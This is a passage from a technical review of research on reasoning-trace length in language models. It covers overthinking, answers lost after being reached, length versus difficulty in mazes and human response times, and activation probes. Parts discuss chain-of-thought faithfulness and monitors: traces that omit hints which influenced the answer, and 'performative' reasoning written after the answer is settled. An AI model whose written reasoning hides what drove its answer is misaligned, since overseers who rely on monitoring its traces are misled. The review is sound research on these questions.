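The contrast between the models may also be partly an artefact of the token limit. Zhai and colleagues give a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace, but Qwen3's longest band averages 8,898 words, which is too long to fit. The two R1 models' longest bands average about 4,500 and 4,700 words, and mathematical text of that length could come close to 8,192 tokens. If the limit applied to the R1 models but not to Qwen3, some of R1's longest attempts would have been cut off before reaching an answer, and the grader would have marked them wrong.

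Even without this issue, the bands mix easy and hard problems. R1's longest band presumably contains mostly hard ones, which it would often get wrong at any length. The drop fits the claim that length is a sign of attempts that are going badly, but it isn't evidence that length causes errors.

Zhai and colleagues attribute overthinking to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length, and they offer a proof based on a simplified model. In the model, a problem requires K successful steps, each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and the reasoner decides when to stop. They claim that when length is not penalized, no reasoner with a finite average trace length can be optimal. This theorem is false as stated, because a reasoner that stops at its Kth success always solves the problem and needs only K/p tries on average (two tries when K = 1 and p = 0.5).

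The proof holds for a reasoner that can't tell whether it has succeeded. For such a reasoner, another try always raises the chance of being right, and a reward that ignores length gives it no reason to stop. The simplified model also assumes that further text never undoes earlier progress, an assumption other researchers have tested directly.

### Answers that turn from right to wrong

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for right answers that models reached and then abandoned. They split each trace at its line breaks. After every piece, they cut the trace off, appended an unfinished sentence in which the model suddenly has the answer, and let the model complete it. They also asked for an answer before the first piece. They counted an attempt as passing from right to wrong if at least one of these forced answers was right but the final answer was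 wrong.

Most of the models they tested answer questions about images. Two answered text-only questions, from GPQA and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition:

| Model and test | Right with no trace | Right after the full trace | Right at some point | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
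| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The "right at some point" column shows the accuracy each model would reach if someone stopped every trace at its first right answer. Doing so requires already knowing the right answers.

Some of the lost answers were probably just guesses. Suppose a model can only guess at a four-option question and makes five independent guesses in its trace, the last of which is its final answer. The chance that at least one of the first four guesses is right and the last is wrong is (1 − 0.75⁴) × 0.75, or 51%. The measure would count all these cases as right answers lost. GPQA traces averaged well over 100 pieces, which left plenty of room for the answer to change.

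Caldarella and colleagues reply that right-to-wrong cases were more common on free-form questions, which are harder to guess, than on multiple-choice ones. Among image questions that a model answered correctly at some point, 24% of the free-form questions and 11% of the multiple-choice ones were right-to-wrong cases. The two kinds of question may differ in other ways, but the AIME results support the reply, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a blind guess is rarely correct. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and several of the reported percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so it is unclear how many answers they are based on.

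Another model classified the errors that caused correct answers to image questions to be lost. Most were misread images or faulty logic, and few were arithmetic mistakes. For example, one question about a food chain asked what would decrease if gulls disappeared. The model answering it first gave the correct answer, krill, then changed it to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

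In such a trace, the additional text did cause the error, because the model would have been right if it had stopped earlier. But overall, Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA was 18.8 points higher with the full trace than with no trace, so the traces corrected more answers than they made wrong.

Stopping early without an answer key didn't help either. In the image models, Caldarella and colleagues ended the trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of consecutive pieces:

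| Rule | Accuracy | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 66.5% | 17.2 pieces |
| Same answer five times | 64.3% | 8.9 pieces |
| Same answer twice | 63.2% | 5.1 pieces |

Accuracy fell only slightly with traces less than a third as long, but it should have risen if length in general caused errors. Caldarella and colleagues also report that the right-to-wrong rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and 14.1% under the two rules. Those figures don't fit their definition. If they shortened the same traces, no shortened trace can contain a right answer that the full one lacks, so the rates could have been at most 12.3% and 13.4%.

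In another of their results, the probability that a model's answer was still right fell to about 0.2 roughly 100 pieces after its first right answer. This drop is less alarming than it looks, because few traces from the image models run that long, and those that do probably come from the questions that were hardest for the model.

### Same plan, different length

Wang and Reid (2026) give the main reply to the idea that length itself lowers accuracy. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, they argue that long attempts look less accurate because they contain different reasoning. To test this, they sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired a shorter attempt with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. The same model wrote both attempts, without any padding or rewriting of the traces.

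A plan is the set of operations in a solution and the way they build on one another. Suppose a shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens and customers return 5 pens. One trace might consist of "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 5 = 91", and another might explain each step in a full sentence. Both traces follow the same plan. A trace that computes 11 × 8 + 3 reaches the same answer by a different plan.

Wang and Reid masked the numbers in each trace so that two attempts could match even if one contained an arithmetic error. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a program first graphed each trace's operations and kept only pairs with the same graph. A language model then checked whether the two masked traces were equivalent. The problems in MATH-500 involve too much algebra for such a graph, so only the language model was used there. To check the matching, Claude Opus 4.8 also assessed 6,065 pairs, including every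 pair in which only one attempt was right.

Those mixed pairs determine the result. Take 1,000 invented pairs in which both attempts are right in 700 and both are wrong in 200. If only the longer attempt is right in 60 pairs and only the shorter in 40, the longer attempts are (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points, more accurate. The actual differences on MATH-500 were:

| Models | Longer minus shorter, first judge | Second judge |
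|---|---|---|
| Models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | +1.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 points | −2.4 points |

In ordinary samples from the reasoning model Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. With the plan held fixed, the relationship shrank to about zero, as it did in the other reasoning models that DeepSeek hadn't trained.

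The DeepSeek models, however, were more accurate on both tests when they wrote more, with the 8-billion-parameter version gaining 4.6 points on GSM8K. Models that other developers built from the same base model with the same teacher and method showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid attribute it to a peculiarity of DeepSeek's released weights. Some models without reasoning training also did better with longer attempts on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points, and Qwen3-0.6B gained 4.6 with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, models without reasoning training showed no gain with the first judge and a loss with the second.

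The near-zero result for most reasoning models is good evidence that length is irrelevant once content is fixed. It also indirectly supports the claim that length is a sign of a struggling attempt, since the penalty for length disappears when both attempts follow the same plan. But the pairing holds the question fixed as well as the plan. If the correlation of −0.252 mixes questions, some of the shift toward zero may come from no longer comparing hard questions with easy ones. A useful control would pair attempts at the same question that follow different plans. Hassid and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty would remain, because their longest attempts did worse even within single questions.

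The experiment provides less evidence about whether length causes errors. Suppose a model finds a sound plan, then switches to a worse one as it keeps writing and gets the answer wrong. Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking, but the judge should reject the pair because the two attempts no longer follow the same plan. The judge might also reject some pairs because one trace contains a mistaken step, which would remove mixed pairs and pull the difference towards zero. The two studies' results are therefore compatible. A model that keeps writing can lose a right answer by changing its reasoning, even if using more words for the same reasoning does no harm.

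### What the extra text does

Wang and Reid also examined what the longer attempt in each pair added. A language model that wasn't told which attempts were right labelled the extra text, distinguishing restatement and elaboration from checking, such as substituting a result back into the problem. They then compared pairs in which only the longer attempt was right with pairs in which only the shorter one was.

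Restatement and elaboration were no more common in one group than in the other, for any model family or either of the two labellers. This may be because restating a step adds words without testing whether the step is right. If a trace contains the mistake 17 × 6 = 112, writing "multiplying 17 by 6 gives 112" preserves the mistake, just as restating a correct product would preserve a correct one. Dividing 112 by 6 would expose the mistake, because the result is about 18.7 instead of 17.

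In both the DeepSeek models and the other reasoning models, checking was more common when only the longer attempt was right. But in the other models, the longer attempt was the only correct one about as often as the shorter attempt was. Where the longer attempt contained no checking, it must therefore have been the only correct one slightly less often than the shorter attempt, so some of the extra text other than checking probably caused errors, or at least accompanied them.

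Wang and Reid varied length deliberately by giving six models a prepared solution to each GSM8K problem and asking only for the answer. Padding a 19-word solution to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. When the models instead received a solution of about 139 words that spelled out the reasoning, accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher than with the padded one. Extra words alone therefore made little difference, but the test added only about 100 words, while the attempts in Hassid and colleagues' data differ by thousands of tokens.

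Wang and Reid rewrote traces in a short and a long form with the same calculations, and the long form typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. But they masked the numbers before the model read either version, which left more content in the long form. A short line such as "6 + 8 = 14" loses nearly all its content when masked, while a sentence about someone who has some toys and buys more still describes what to do. The result therefore doesn't contradict the claim that length is irrelevant once content is fixed.

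Wrong attempts also contain more signs of trouble than right attempts of similar length. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) divided 960 attempts by a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model at AIME 2024 problems into five groups by length. Accuracy fell from each group to the next longer one. Within every group, wrong attempts contained more repeated calculations and self-contradictions per 100 words than right ones. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and found more of them in wrong attempts than in right ones of similar length, except in DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics.

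Checking accompanies right answers in Wang and Reid's pairs, while recalculation accompanies wrong ones in Lee and colleagues' data. Differences between the comparisons may explain this. Lee and colleagues pooled problems, and a hard problem can produce both repeated calculations and wrong answers. They also counted a number only when the model derived it at least three times, which suggests unproductive repetition more than useful checking.

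Lee and colleagues then compared ways of training the model. One gave right answers a bonus for brevity. Another, called DASH, split each trace at the points where the model stated an answer, then encouraged the parts that led to a right answer and discouraged those that led to a wrong one. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 57.0% with plain GRPO, 56.9% with the brevity bonus and 57.5% with DASH. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that does not divide by length, raised accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%. Rewarding the useful parts of a trace therefore improved accuracy slightly, while rewarding brevity did not improve it on average.

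*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that a label for second-guessing, meaning excessive doubt or repeated returns to the same options, was the strongest predictor of stereotyped answers in two Qwen3 models. Trace length alone didn't account for the link.

### Accuracy and disclosure

All these experiments weaken the case that a long trace indicates useful deliberation. The extra text may be restatement or a failed attempt, and is only sometimes a check that improves the answer. But none of the experiments on accuracy tested whether traces include the factors that influenced the answer.

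Like the GRPO length bias, the accuracy results can't explain Chen and colleagues' finding, because when the hint names a wrong answer, traces that disclose the hint and traces that omit it both end in a wrong answer. Overthinking is a reason to doubt that longer traces produce better answers, but it isn't evidence that they leave anything out.

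## Whether length tracks difficulty: maze solvers and human response times

Among attempts at the same question, the longest are usually the least accurate. Comparing different questions tests whether models write more when a problem is harder. Chen and colleagues found that traces omitting the hint are longer, and one explanation is that these traces come from harder questions. That explanation works only if models write more on harder questions. An experiment with mazes suggests that length tracks difficulty only on familiar problems. Trace length correlates with human response times on many kinds of reasoning task, though often weakly.

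### Mazes with a known amount of work

For most questions, nobody knows exactly how much work a solution takes. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues avoided this problem by using mazes. They defined a maze's difficulty as the number of operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, performs to solve it.

A* records the number of steps from the start to each cell it discovers and an estimate of the steps from there to the goal. In this experiment, the estimate was the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly picks the cell on its list with the lowest sum of the two and adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, until it picks the goal.

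The researchers logged each newly discovered cell as a "create" line and each picked cell as a "close" line. In their example, the start is at (18, 11) and the goal at (15, 12), four steps away. The log begins with a close line for the start and create lines for its four neighbours. Two of these are three steps from the goal and two are five, so A* picks the nearer ones first. The log has 25 lines of five tokens each, or 125 tokens.

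Palod and colleagues generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters on the mazes, their A* search logs and their solutions, for about four passes through the data. The model started from random weights and had a vocabulary of 944 tokens, so its training included no ordinary language. Given a new maze, it writes a search log as its trace and then a path.

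The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes, and trace length visibly tracked the length of the A* logs. The researchers then gave it 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. It produced only 5 valid paths, and some traces reached the 32,000-token limit without a solution. The correlation also disappeared on mazes with walls scattered at random over 30–50% of the grid, and on cave-like mazes made by a random walk. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it requires. They attribute the correlation on Wilson mazes to approximate recall.

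### What the maze result can support

The empty grids may not be as easy as they look, because when several cells have equal sums, this version of A* works through all of them. In the printed example, it closed all eight cells of the rectangle between start and goal, although the path contains only five. The open area is 22 cells on each side, so a start and goal in opposite corners would make A* close 484 cells. Even then, a correct log would have fewer than 5,000 tokens, so a trace of 32,000 tokens reflects a breakdown of the search rather than unusual thoroughness.

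The grids were also unlike anything in the training set. A Wilson maze has exactly one route between any two open cells, while an open area has many. A model that can continue a log through narrow corridors may fail to do so in open space. Since 95 of the 100 attempts failed, the trace lengths mostly reflect how the model fails. A fairer test would use unfamiliar mazes that the model can still solve, and compare the lengths of its successful traces with those of the A* logs.

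Palod and colleagues' evidence for the missing correlation is informal. They show scatter plots but give no correlation coefficients. On the empty grids, they infer little correlation because few points lie near the line where the model's trace and the A* log are equally long. But if the model's traces were always twice as long as the A* logs, the correlation would be perfect and no points would lie on that line. The generator for the scattered-wall mazes also rejected instances that were too easy, which narrows the range of difficulty and makes any correlation harder to see.

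Some evidence also suggests that a model trained to copy traces is a poor substitute for one trained by reinforcement learning. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared trace length with human response time on six reasoning tasks. The correlation averaged 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 but only 0.34 for six smaller models trained to imitate R1's traces. It was 0.53 for six instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families that were not trained on R1's traces, so the imitators' smaller size doesn't explain the drop.

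Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to imitators lengthening every response by a constant factor of about 2.44. That can't be the reason, because multiplying every length by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. The factor comes from averages for whole models, adjusted for accuracy, so it doesn't show how an imitator divides its tokens among questions. The lower correlation is still evidence against generalising from the maze model to R1.

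Large reasoning models can also write shorter traces as problems get harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on puzzles of adjustable complexity. In most of the experiments, traces grew with complexity up to a point that differed between models, then shrank, even though the models were well below their token limits. A short trace can therefore come from an easy puzzle or from one far beyond the model's ability.

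The maze experiment is still a reason not to assume that a correlation between trace length and difficulty on familiar tasks will hold on new ones. A model can show the correlation on the kind of problem it was trained on and lose it elsewhere.

### Trace length and human response times

Human response times can measure the difficulty of questions that have no known minimum amount of work. A study by de Varda and colleagues, which MIT News reported in November 2025, began this line of research. As *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* summarises the results, the correlation between the length of R1's traces and human response time averaged 0.57 within each task. Between the averages of the seven tasks, the correlation was 0.97. The second figure shows that R1 produces longer traces for the kinds of task that take people longer, but it rests on only seven points and doesn't apply to individual questions.

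Question length alone could produce such correlations, because people take longer to read a long question and models may write more about it. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for question length. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants had to choose the correct explanation, that his phone rang during a performance, over the alternative that he jumped up in front of everyone.

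Arthur tested 120 people on 160 items, with each person answering 40. Item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, so Arthur used partial correlations, which remove the effect of item length from both response time and trace length before comparing them. The last column below converts each correlation into the percentage of item pairs in which the item that took people longer for its length also got the longer trace for its length. This conversion assumes bell-shaped distributions, and chance would give 50%.

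| Model | Partial correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.552 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.359 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.327 | 61% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.303 | 60% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.263 | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking | 0.229 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning training) | 0.197 | 56% |

All eight correlations are statistically significant. Arthur argues that they are especially informative because abductive items have no formal features that reveal their difficulty, whereas in a logic puzzle a model might have learned that certain forms call for more text. But DeepSeek-V3, which was only told to think step by step, also wrote more on the items that took people longer. Its correlation didn't differ significantly from R1's, so the study gives little evidence that reasoning training creates the link. The test treated the two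 correlations as coming from separate samples, although both models answered the same items. A paired test would have had a better chance of detecting a difference.

Arithmetic allows a more detailed comparison because experimenters can change one source of difficulty at a time. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* compared addition with subtraction, problems with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the GPT-OSS models wrote more on the version that people find harder. Only about 16 of these comparisons are independent, because each was repeated at three effort settings that barely changed the length of the traces. Problems with three numbers also take more tokens to copy out, regardless of difficulty.

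The result for carrying is harder to explain by copying. Carrying slowed people significantly when problems were written in digits but not in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's trace lengths showed the same pattern. This counts against the suggestion by Vankov and colleagues, critics of the original study, that trace length may reflect learned habits of verbosity. They had cited long traces for questions such as "2 + 2". De Varda and colleagues replied that models may have a minimum trace length for trivial questions and still write more as questions get harder.

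On other tasks, the link is weaker or absent. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. For five reasoning models, the rank correlation between trace length and human response time was between 0.16 and 0.30. By the same conversion as before, the puzzle that took people longer got the longer trace in only about 55–60% of pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlation was −0.05. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used tasks with invented words and found a positive but inconsistent link for o4-mini and none for R1. Each comparison had 50 items, too few to reliably detect a correlation as weak as those on H-ARC.

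Averaging over many models makes the pattern look much cleaner. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental abilities, the mean token count per question rose steadily with difficulty. The paper concludes that essentially every model writes more on harder questions, but averages across models can't establish that. The token counts also include the question itself, so longer questions would contribute to the rise.

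Several researchers warn against reading too much into these correlations. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares people and models on content moderation dilemmas, notes that the correlations don't show that the two use similar algorithms. This matters more for cognitive science than for judging traces, because length could be a sign of difficulty even if people and models solved every problem in completely different ways.

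### The least text a problem needs

The total length of a trace includes unnecessary text, so some researchers instead measure difficulty by the smallest amount of reasoning that leads to a right answer.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) calls the number of tokens a model needs to solve a problem the problem's "token complexity". The experimenters gave a model the same question with many different prompts, which led to responses of different lengths. On one question, responses above about 53 tokens were right and shorter ones were wrong, with two exceptions. The paper's hypothesis is that for each question, each model has a threshold above which it is always right. That can't hold for long traces in general, since models sometimes lose a right answer by writing more.

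Caldarella and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a question's difficulty for a model as the number of pieces of the trace that come before the first correct forced answer. Any text after that answer doesn't change the difficulty. If the model answers correctly without a trace, the difficulty is zero.

By this definition, the minimum is bound to correlate with accuracy without a trace, because every question answered correctly without one gets the lowest possible value. Since the correlation is partly built in, it is weak evidence that a model adjusts its total trace length to the problem. Lucky guesses can also make the minimum too low, especially on multiple-choice questions. Finding the minimum requires knowing the right answer and forcing the model to answer many times, so it can't be determined from a finished trace alone.

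For some problems, there is a mathematical lower limit on the trace length needed to solve them. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) analyses an idealised model that can carry only a fixed amount of information from one part of the input to another at each step. It proves that the number of trace tokens this model needs to decide whether a path connects two points in a network is at least proportional to the number of connections. To decide which of two symbols is in the majority, the model needs a number of tokens at least proportional to the length of the input. To solve every instance of such problems, the model therefore needs longer traces for larger instances. But the proof sets no upper limit on trace length, and a model can still write too little and guess.

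### Registering difficulty and allocating effort

A model can write more on hard problems without using the extra text well. Wang distinguishes "difficulty registration", whether duration varies with the problem's difficulty, from "deliberation allocation", how an agent distributes further work once it meets a difficulty. Two students might both spend longest on the hardest exam question, but one continues only when a solution seems near, while the other keeps going even when stuck. Ranking the questions by average time could give the same order for both students, even though they allocate their effort differently.

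To compare people and models on allocation, Wang uses the d-ratio:

d = (mean log duration of wrong attempts − mean log duration of right attempts) / pooled standard deviation

Duration is measured in seconds for people and in tokens for reasoning models. The d-ratio uses logarithms to compare durations proportionally and divides by the standard deviation to remove the units. It is positive when wrong attempts are longer than right ones. On H-ARC, the models' wrong traces were typically about 2.2 times as long as their right ones, while people's wrong attempts were about 8% shorter than their right ones.

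The d-ratio mixes two effects, because hard items take longer and produce more errors. Wang therefore estimated how duration differs between right and wrong attempts at the same item. In the last two columns, a positive number means right attempts were longer: +0.24 means they were 27% longer, and −0.27 means they were 24% shorter.

| Task | d-ratio, people | d-ratio, models | Same item, people | Same item, models |
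|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC (visual puzzles) | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 | +0.24 | −0.27 |
| INTUIT (intuitive judgements) | +0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Cortes (relational reasoning) | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | +0.42 | +0.31 |

(The H-ARC range covers the four models with enough data. The human figure of +0.10 on INTUIT isn't statistically significant.)

On H-ARC, people and models have opposite signs on both measures. The d-ratio for people is close to zero because two effects nearly cancel. Easy puzzles take less time and are solved more often, but among attempts at the same puzzle, the successful ones take longer. For models, the two effects reinforce each other. The models' d-ratios are also large because they rarely succeeded. QwQ-32B solved 20 of 400 puzzles and R1 solved 61 of 298, so their right answers probably come mostly from the easiest puzzles. Comparing attempts at the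 same puzzle therefore gives better evidence that people and models differ.

Even that comparison is indirect for models, because the data include only one attempt per model on each puzzle. It compares different models on the same puzzle and doesn't show what happens when one model tries a puzzle several times. The repeated attempts in Hassid and colleagues' experiments do point in the same direction, however.

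Part of the difference on H-ARC may come from how response time is measured. People build their answer by editing a grid, and their times include this editing, while the models' token counts exclude the final answer. Someone who gives up may leave the grid unfinished. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the human figure fell from +0.24 to +0.125. Wang treats the edits as a sign of continued engagement with the puzzle, but some of them are just the work of entering a solution.

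Cortes is an exception, because correct attempts were longer than wrong ones on the same item for both people and models, although each model made only 5 to 8 errors. The separate figures for the two groups, +0.31 and +0.42, differ by only 0.11, but when Wang fitted both groups together, the difference was −0.97. The joint analysis assumes that an item lengthens human attempts and model traces by the same percentage. If hard items lengthen traces more, the analysis attributes the excess to errors. The separate and joint results are much closer for H-ARC and INTUIT, so the evidence for a real difference between people and models comes mainly from those two tasks.

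A positive d-ratio doesn't prove that a model allocates its effort badly. In Wang's account, further work is worthwhile when the expected improvement outweighs the effort required, and an attempt can fail after a series of worthwhile steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of finding the solution in every 1,000 tokens, and stops when it succeeds or reaches 10,000 tokens. It would solve 65% of the problems, with successful traces averaging about 4,600 tokens and failed ones always reaching 10,000. If it gave up after 3,000 tokens, its longest traces would be much shorter, but it would solve only 27%.

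The opposite signs therefore show that long attempts tend to end differently for people and models on these tasks, but they don't show which stopping rule is better. Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated attempts by the same model at the same item. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, persistence helps on average, even if the longest traces usually fail.

### From averages to a single trace

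The correlations with human response time describe groups of questions, and chance can change the length of a single trace considerably. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on each item at the recommended sampling settings. For a typical item, the standard deviation of the log token count was 0.42. If the logarithms are natural and the distribution is bell-shaped, then in half of all pairs of attempts at the same question, one trace is at least about 1.5 times as long as the other. For R1, the factor is about 1.2.

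Averaging removes much of this noise. With 25 runs per item, the correlation between GPT-OSS-20B's trace length and human response time was 0.55, up from 0.41 with a single run in which the model always chose the most probable token. Some of the gain may be due to the change in sampling. Still, the average length of several traces is a better sign of a question's difficulty than the length of a single trace.

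Someone who sees one long trace also doesn't know how much the model usually writes on that kind of question. Even when a question is hard, its trace may be long because the solution needs many steps, the attempt has gone wrong, or the question is unlike the training data.

Difficulty is a plausible source of the extra length in traces that omit the hint in the hint tests, since most of the reasoning tasks studied show at least a weak link between difficulty and length. The results also suggest that testing this explanation would take about 8 traces per question generated without the hint for R1, and 18 or 19 for the two other models that Arthur sampled repeatedly, because the correlations became stable at those numbers.

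## Text written after the answer is settled

A model may keep writing long after it could have given the same answer. If so, much of the trace's length is text the model didn't use to reach that answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested for this by making the model answer after each sentence of its trace, much as Caldarella and colleagues later did. If an early answer matches the one given after the full trace, the model didn't need the rest. Lanham and colleagues warn that this is not a complete test of faithfulness, because text written after the conclusion can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

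### Reading an answer from activations

Asking for an early answer interrupts the model. A probe avoids this because it is a small classifier that predicts something about the model from its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose. They collected complete traces, recorded the activations at every token and labelled each trace with the model's final answer, right or wrong. They trained the probes on opening portions of random length so that the probes would work at any point in a trace.

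A probe that used the activations of only one token predicted the answer 32% of the time, barely above the chance rate of 28%. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which combines all the tokens so far. In simplified form:

weight of token t = exp(q · h_t) / sum of exp(q · h_s) over all tokens s so far

scores for A, B, C and D = W × (weighted average of the activations)

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the values of q and W. The first formula gives more weight to tokens that carry information about the answer, and the second turns the weighted average of the activations into a score for each option. For DeepSeek-R1, this probe was right 88% of the time on new general-knowledge questions, averaged over all points in the trace.

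A probe might compute the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. To test this, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This doesn't rule it out, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so any probe trained on them would score at chance. A classifier this simple is unlikely to be able to solve exam questions, which is better evidence that the probe reads the answers from the model.

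### Easy and hard questions

The main experiment used R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA Diamond, which requires more steps of reasoning. At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues compared the probe's prediction with a forced answer and with the judgement of a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor received the text so far and named the option the model seemed to favour, or returned "N/A" if the text showed no preference.

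On MMLU-Redux, the probe could often read the answer from the start. In 215 of 522 R1 traces and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS traces, it gave one option a probability of at least 90% at the beginning and never fell below that level. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

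Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. They measure how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises over a trace than that of the probe or the forced answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe improves from 85% to 95% while the monitor improves from 45% to 95%. The gains are 0.10 and 0.50, so the difference is about 0.40. A value near zero means the written reasoning and the readable answer developed together.

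| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the tests is strong for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, so they might understate how readable the answers to GPQA questions are. But forced answers, which need no training, show the same contrast.

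A large gap between the probe and the monitor shows that the trace had not yet disclosed the option the model was leaning towards. The monitor was told to treat a neutral review of the options as no evidence, so it will lag behind the probe whenever a trace starts with one. The gap doesn't show whether the review could still have changed the answer, so it doesn't prove that the text was useless.

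Model size also mattered. In the R1 family, probes could read the answer to an MMLU-Redux question earlier in larger models, while the probe for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance. Two models can therefore write equally long traces about the same question when only one of them needs the text to reach its answer.

Signs of doubt were less common in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps in those traces and 4.5% of steps in others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty and occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because R1's overall rate of 3.8% implies that about 15% of these moments came from the high-confidence traces. The grouping also accounts for part of the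 difference, since any reconsideration that lowered the probe's confidence below 90% moved the trace into the other group.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

Boppana and colleagues also ended R1's traces as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux with a 95% threshold, and 50% on GPQA Diamond with an 80% threshold. In both cases it kept 97% of the original accuracy, which for a model that normally gets 90 questions in 100 right would mean getting about 87 right. The paper's summary instead gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond "with similar accuracy".

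Stopping early saved half the tokens even on GPQA Diamond, which limits the contrast between easy and hard questions. Although R1's text and its readable answer developed together there, much of the trace came after the point where stopping would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

### What a probe cannot show

An answer that a probe can read isn't necessarily final. Another of R1's questions asked for the output of a print command in Python 3. The probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after R1 had discussed each option. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. We should expect such reversals even with a well-calibrated probe, since its predictions at 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten.

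The accuracy of a probe's prediction can also depend on text that the model has yet to write. Suppose a model leans towards 391 as the product of 17 and 23, then does the multiplication and confirms it. A probe that predicted 391 before the multiplication was correct, but an error in the multiplication might have changed the model's answer.

A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe finds. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-9B during a bracket-matching task. The probes recovered task-relevant information with 82% accuracy, although the model got none of the answers right. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures when a model's preference for an answer becomes stable. For similar reasons, it makes no claim about whether the trace is faithful or what controls the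 final answer.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the component associated with the answer token changed whether the answer was right in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, and in 55% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs on a logic test. The component seems to affect the answer, but the model could still be using the text, because the text may be what keeps that component up to date. Across nine models and seven tests, the paper found that the internal signal and the written answer were aligned on only 61.9% of steps.

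### Cutting the remaining text and altering it

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and forced the model to answer, to find where its answer settles. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that produces the largest rise in the model's confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly.

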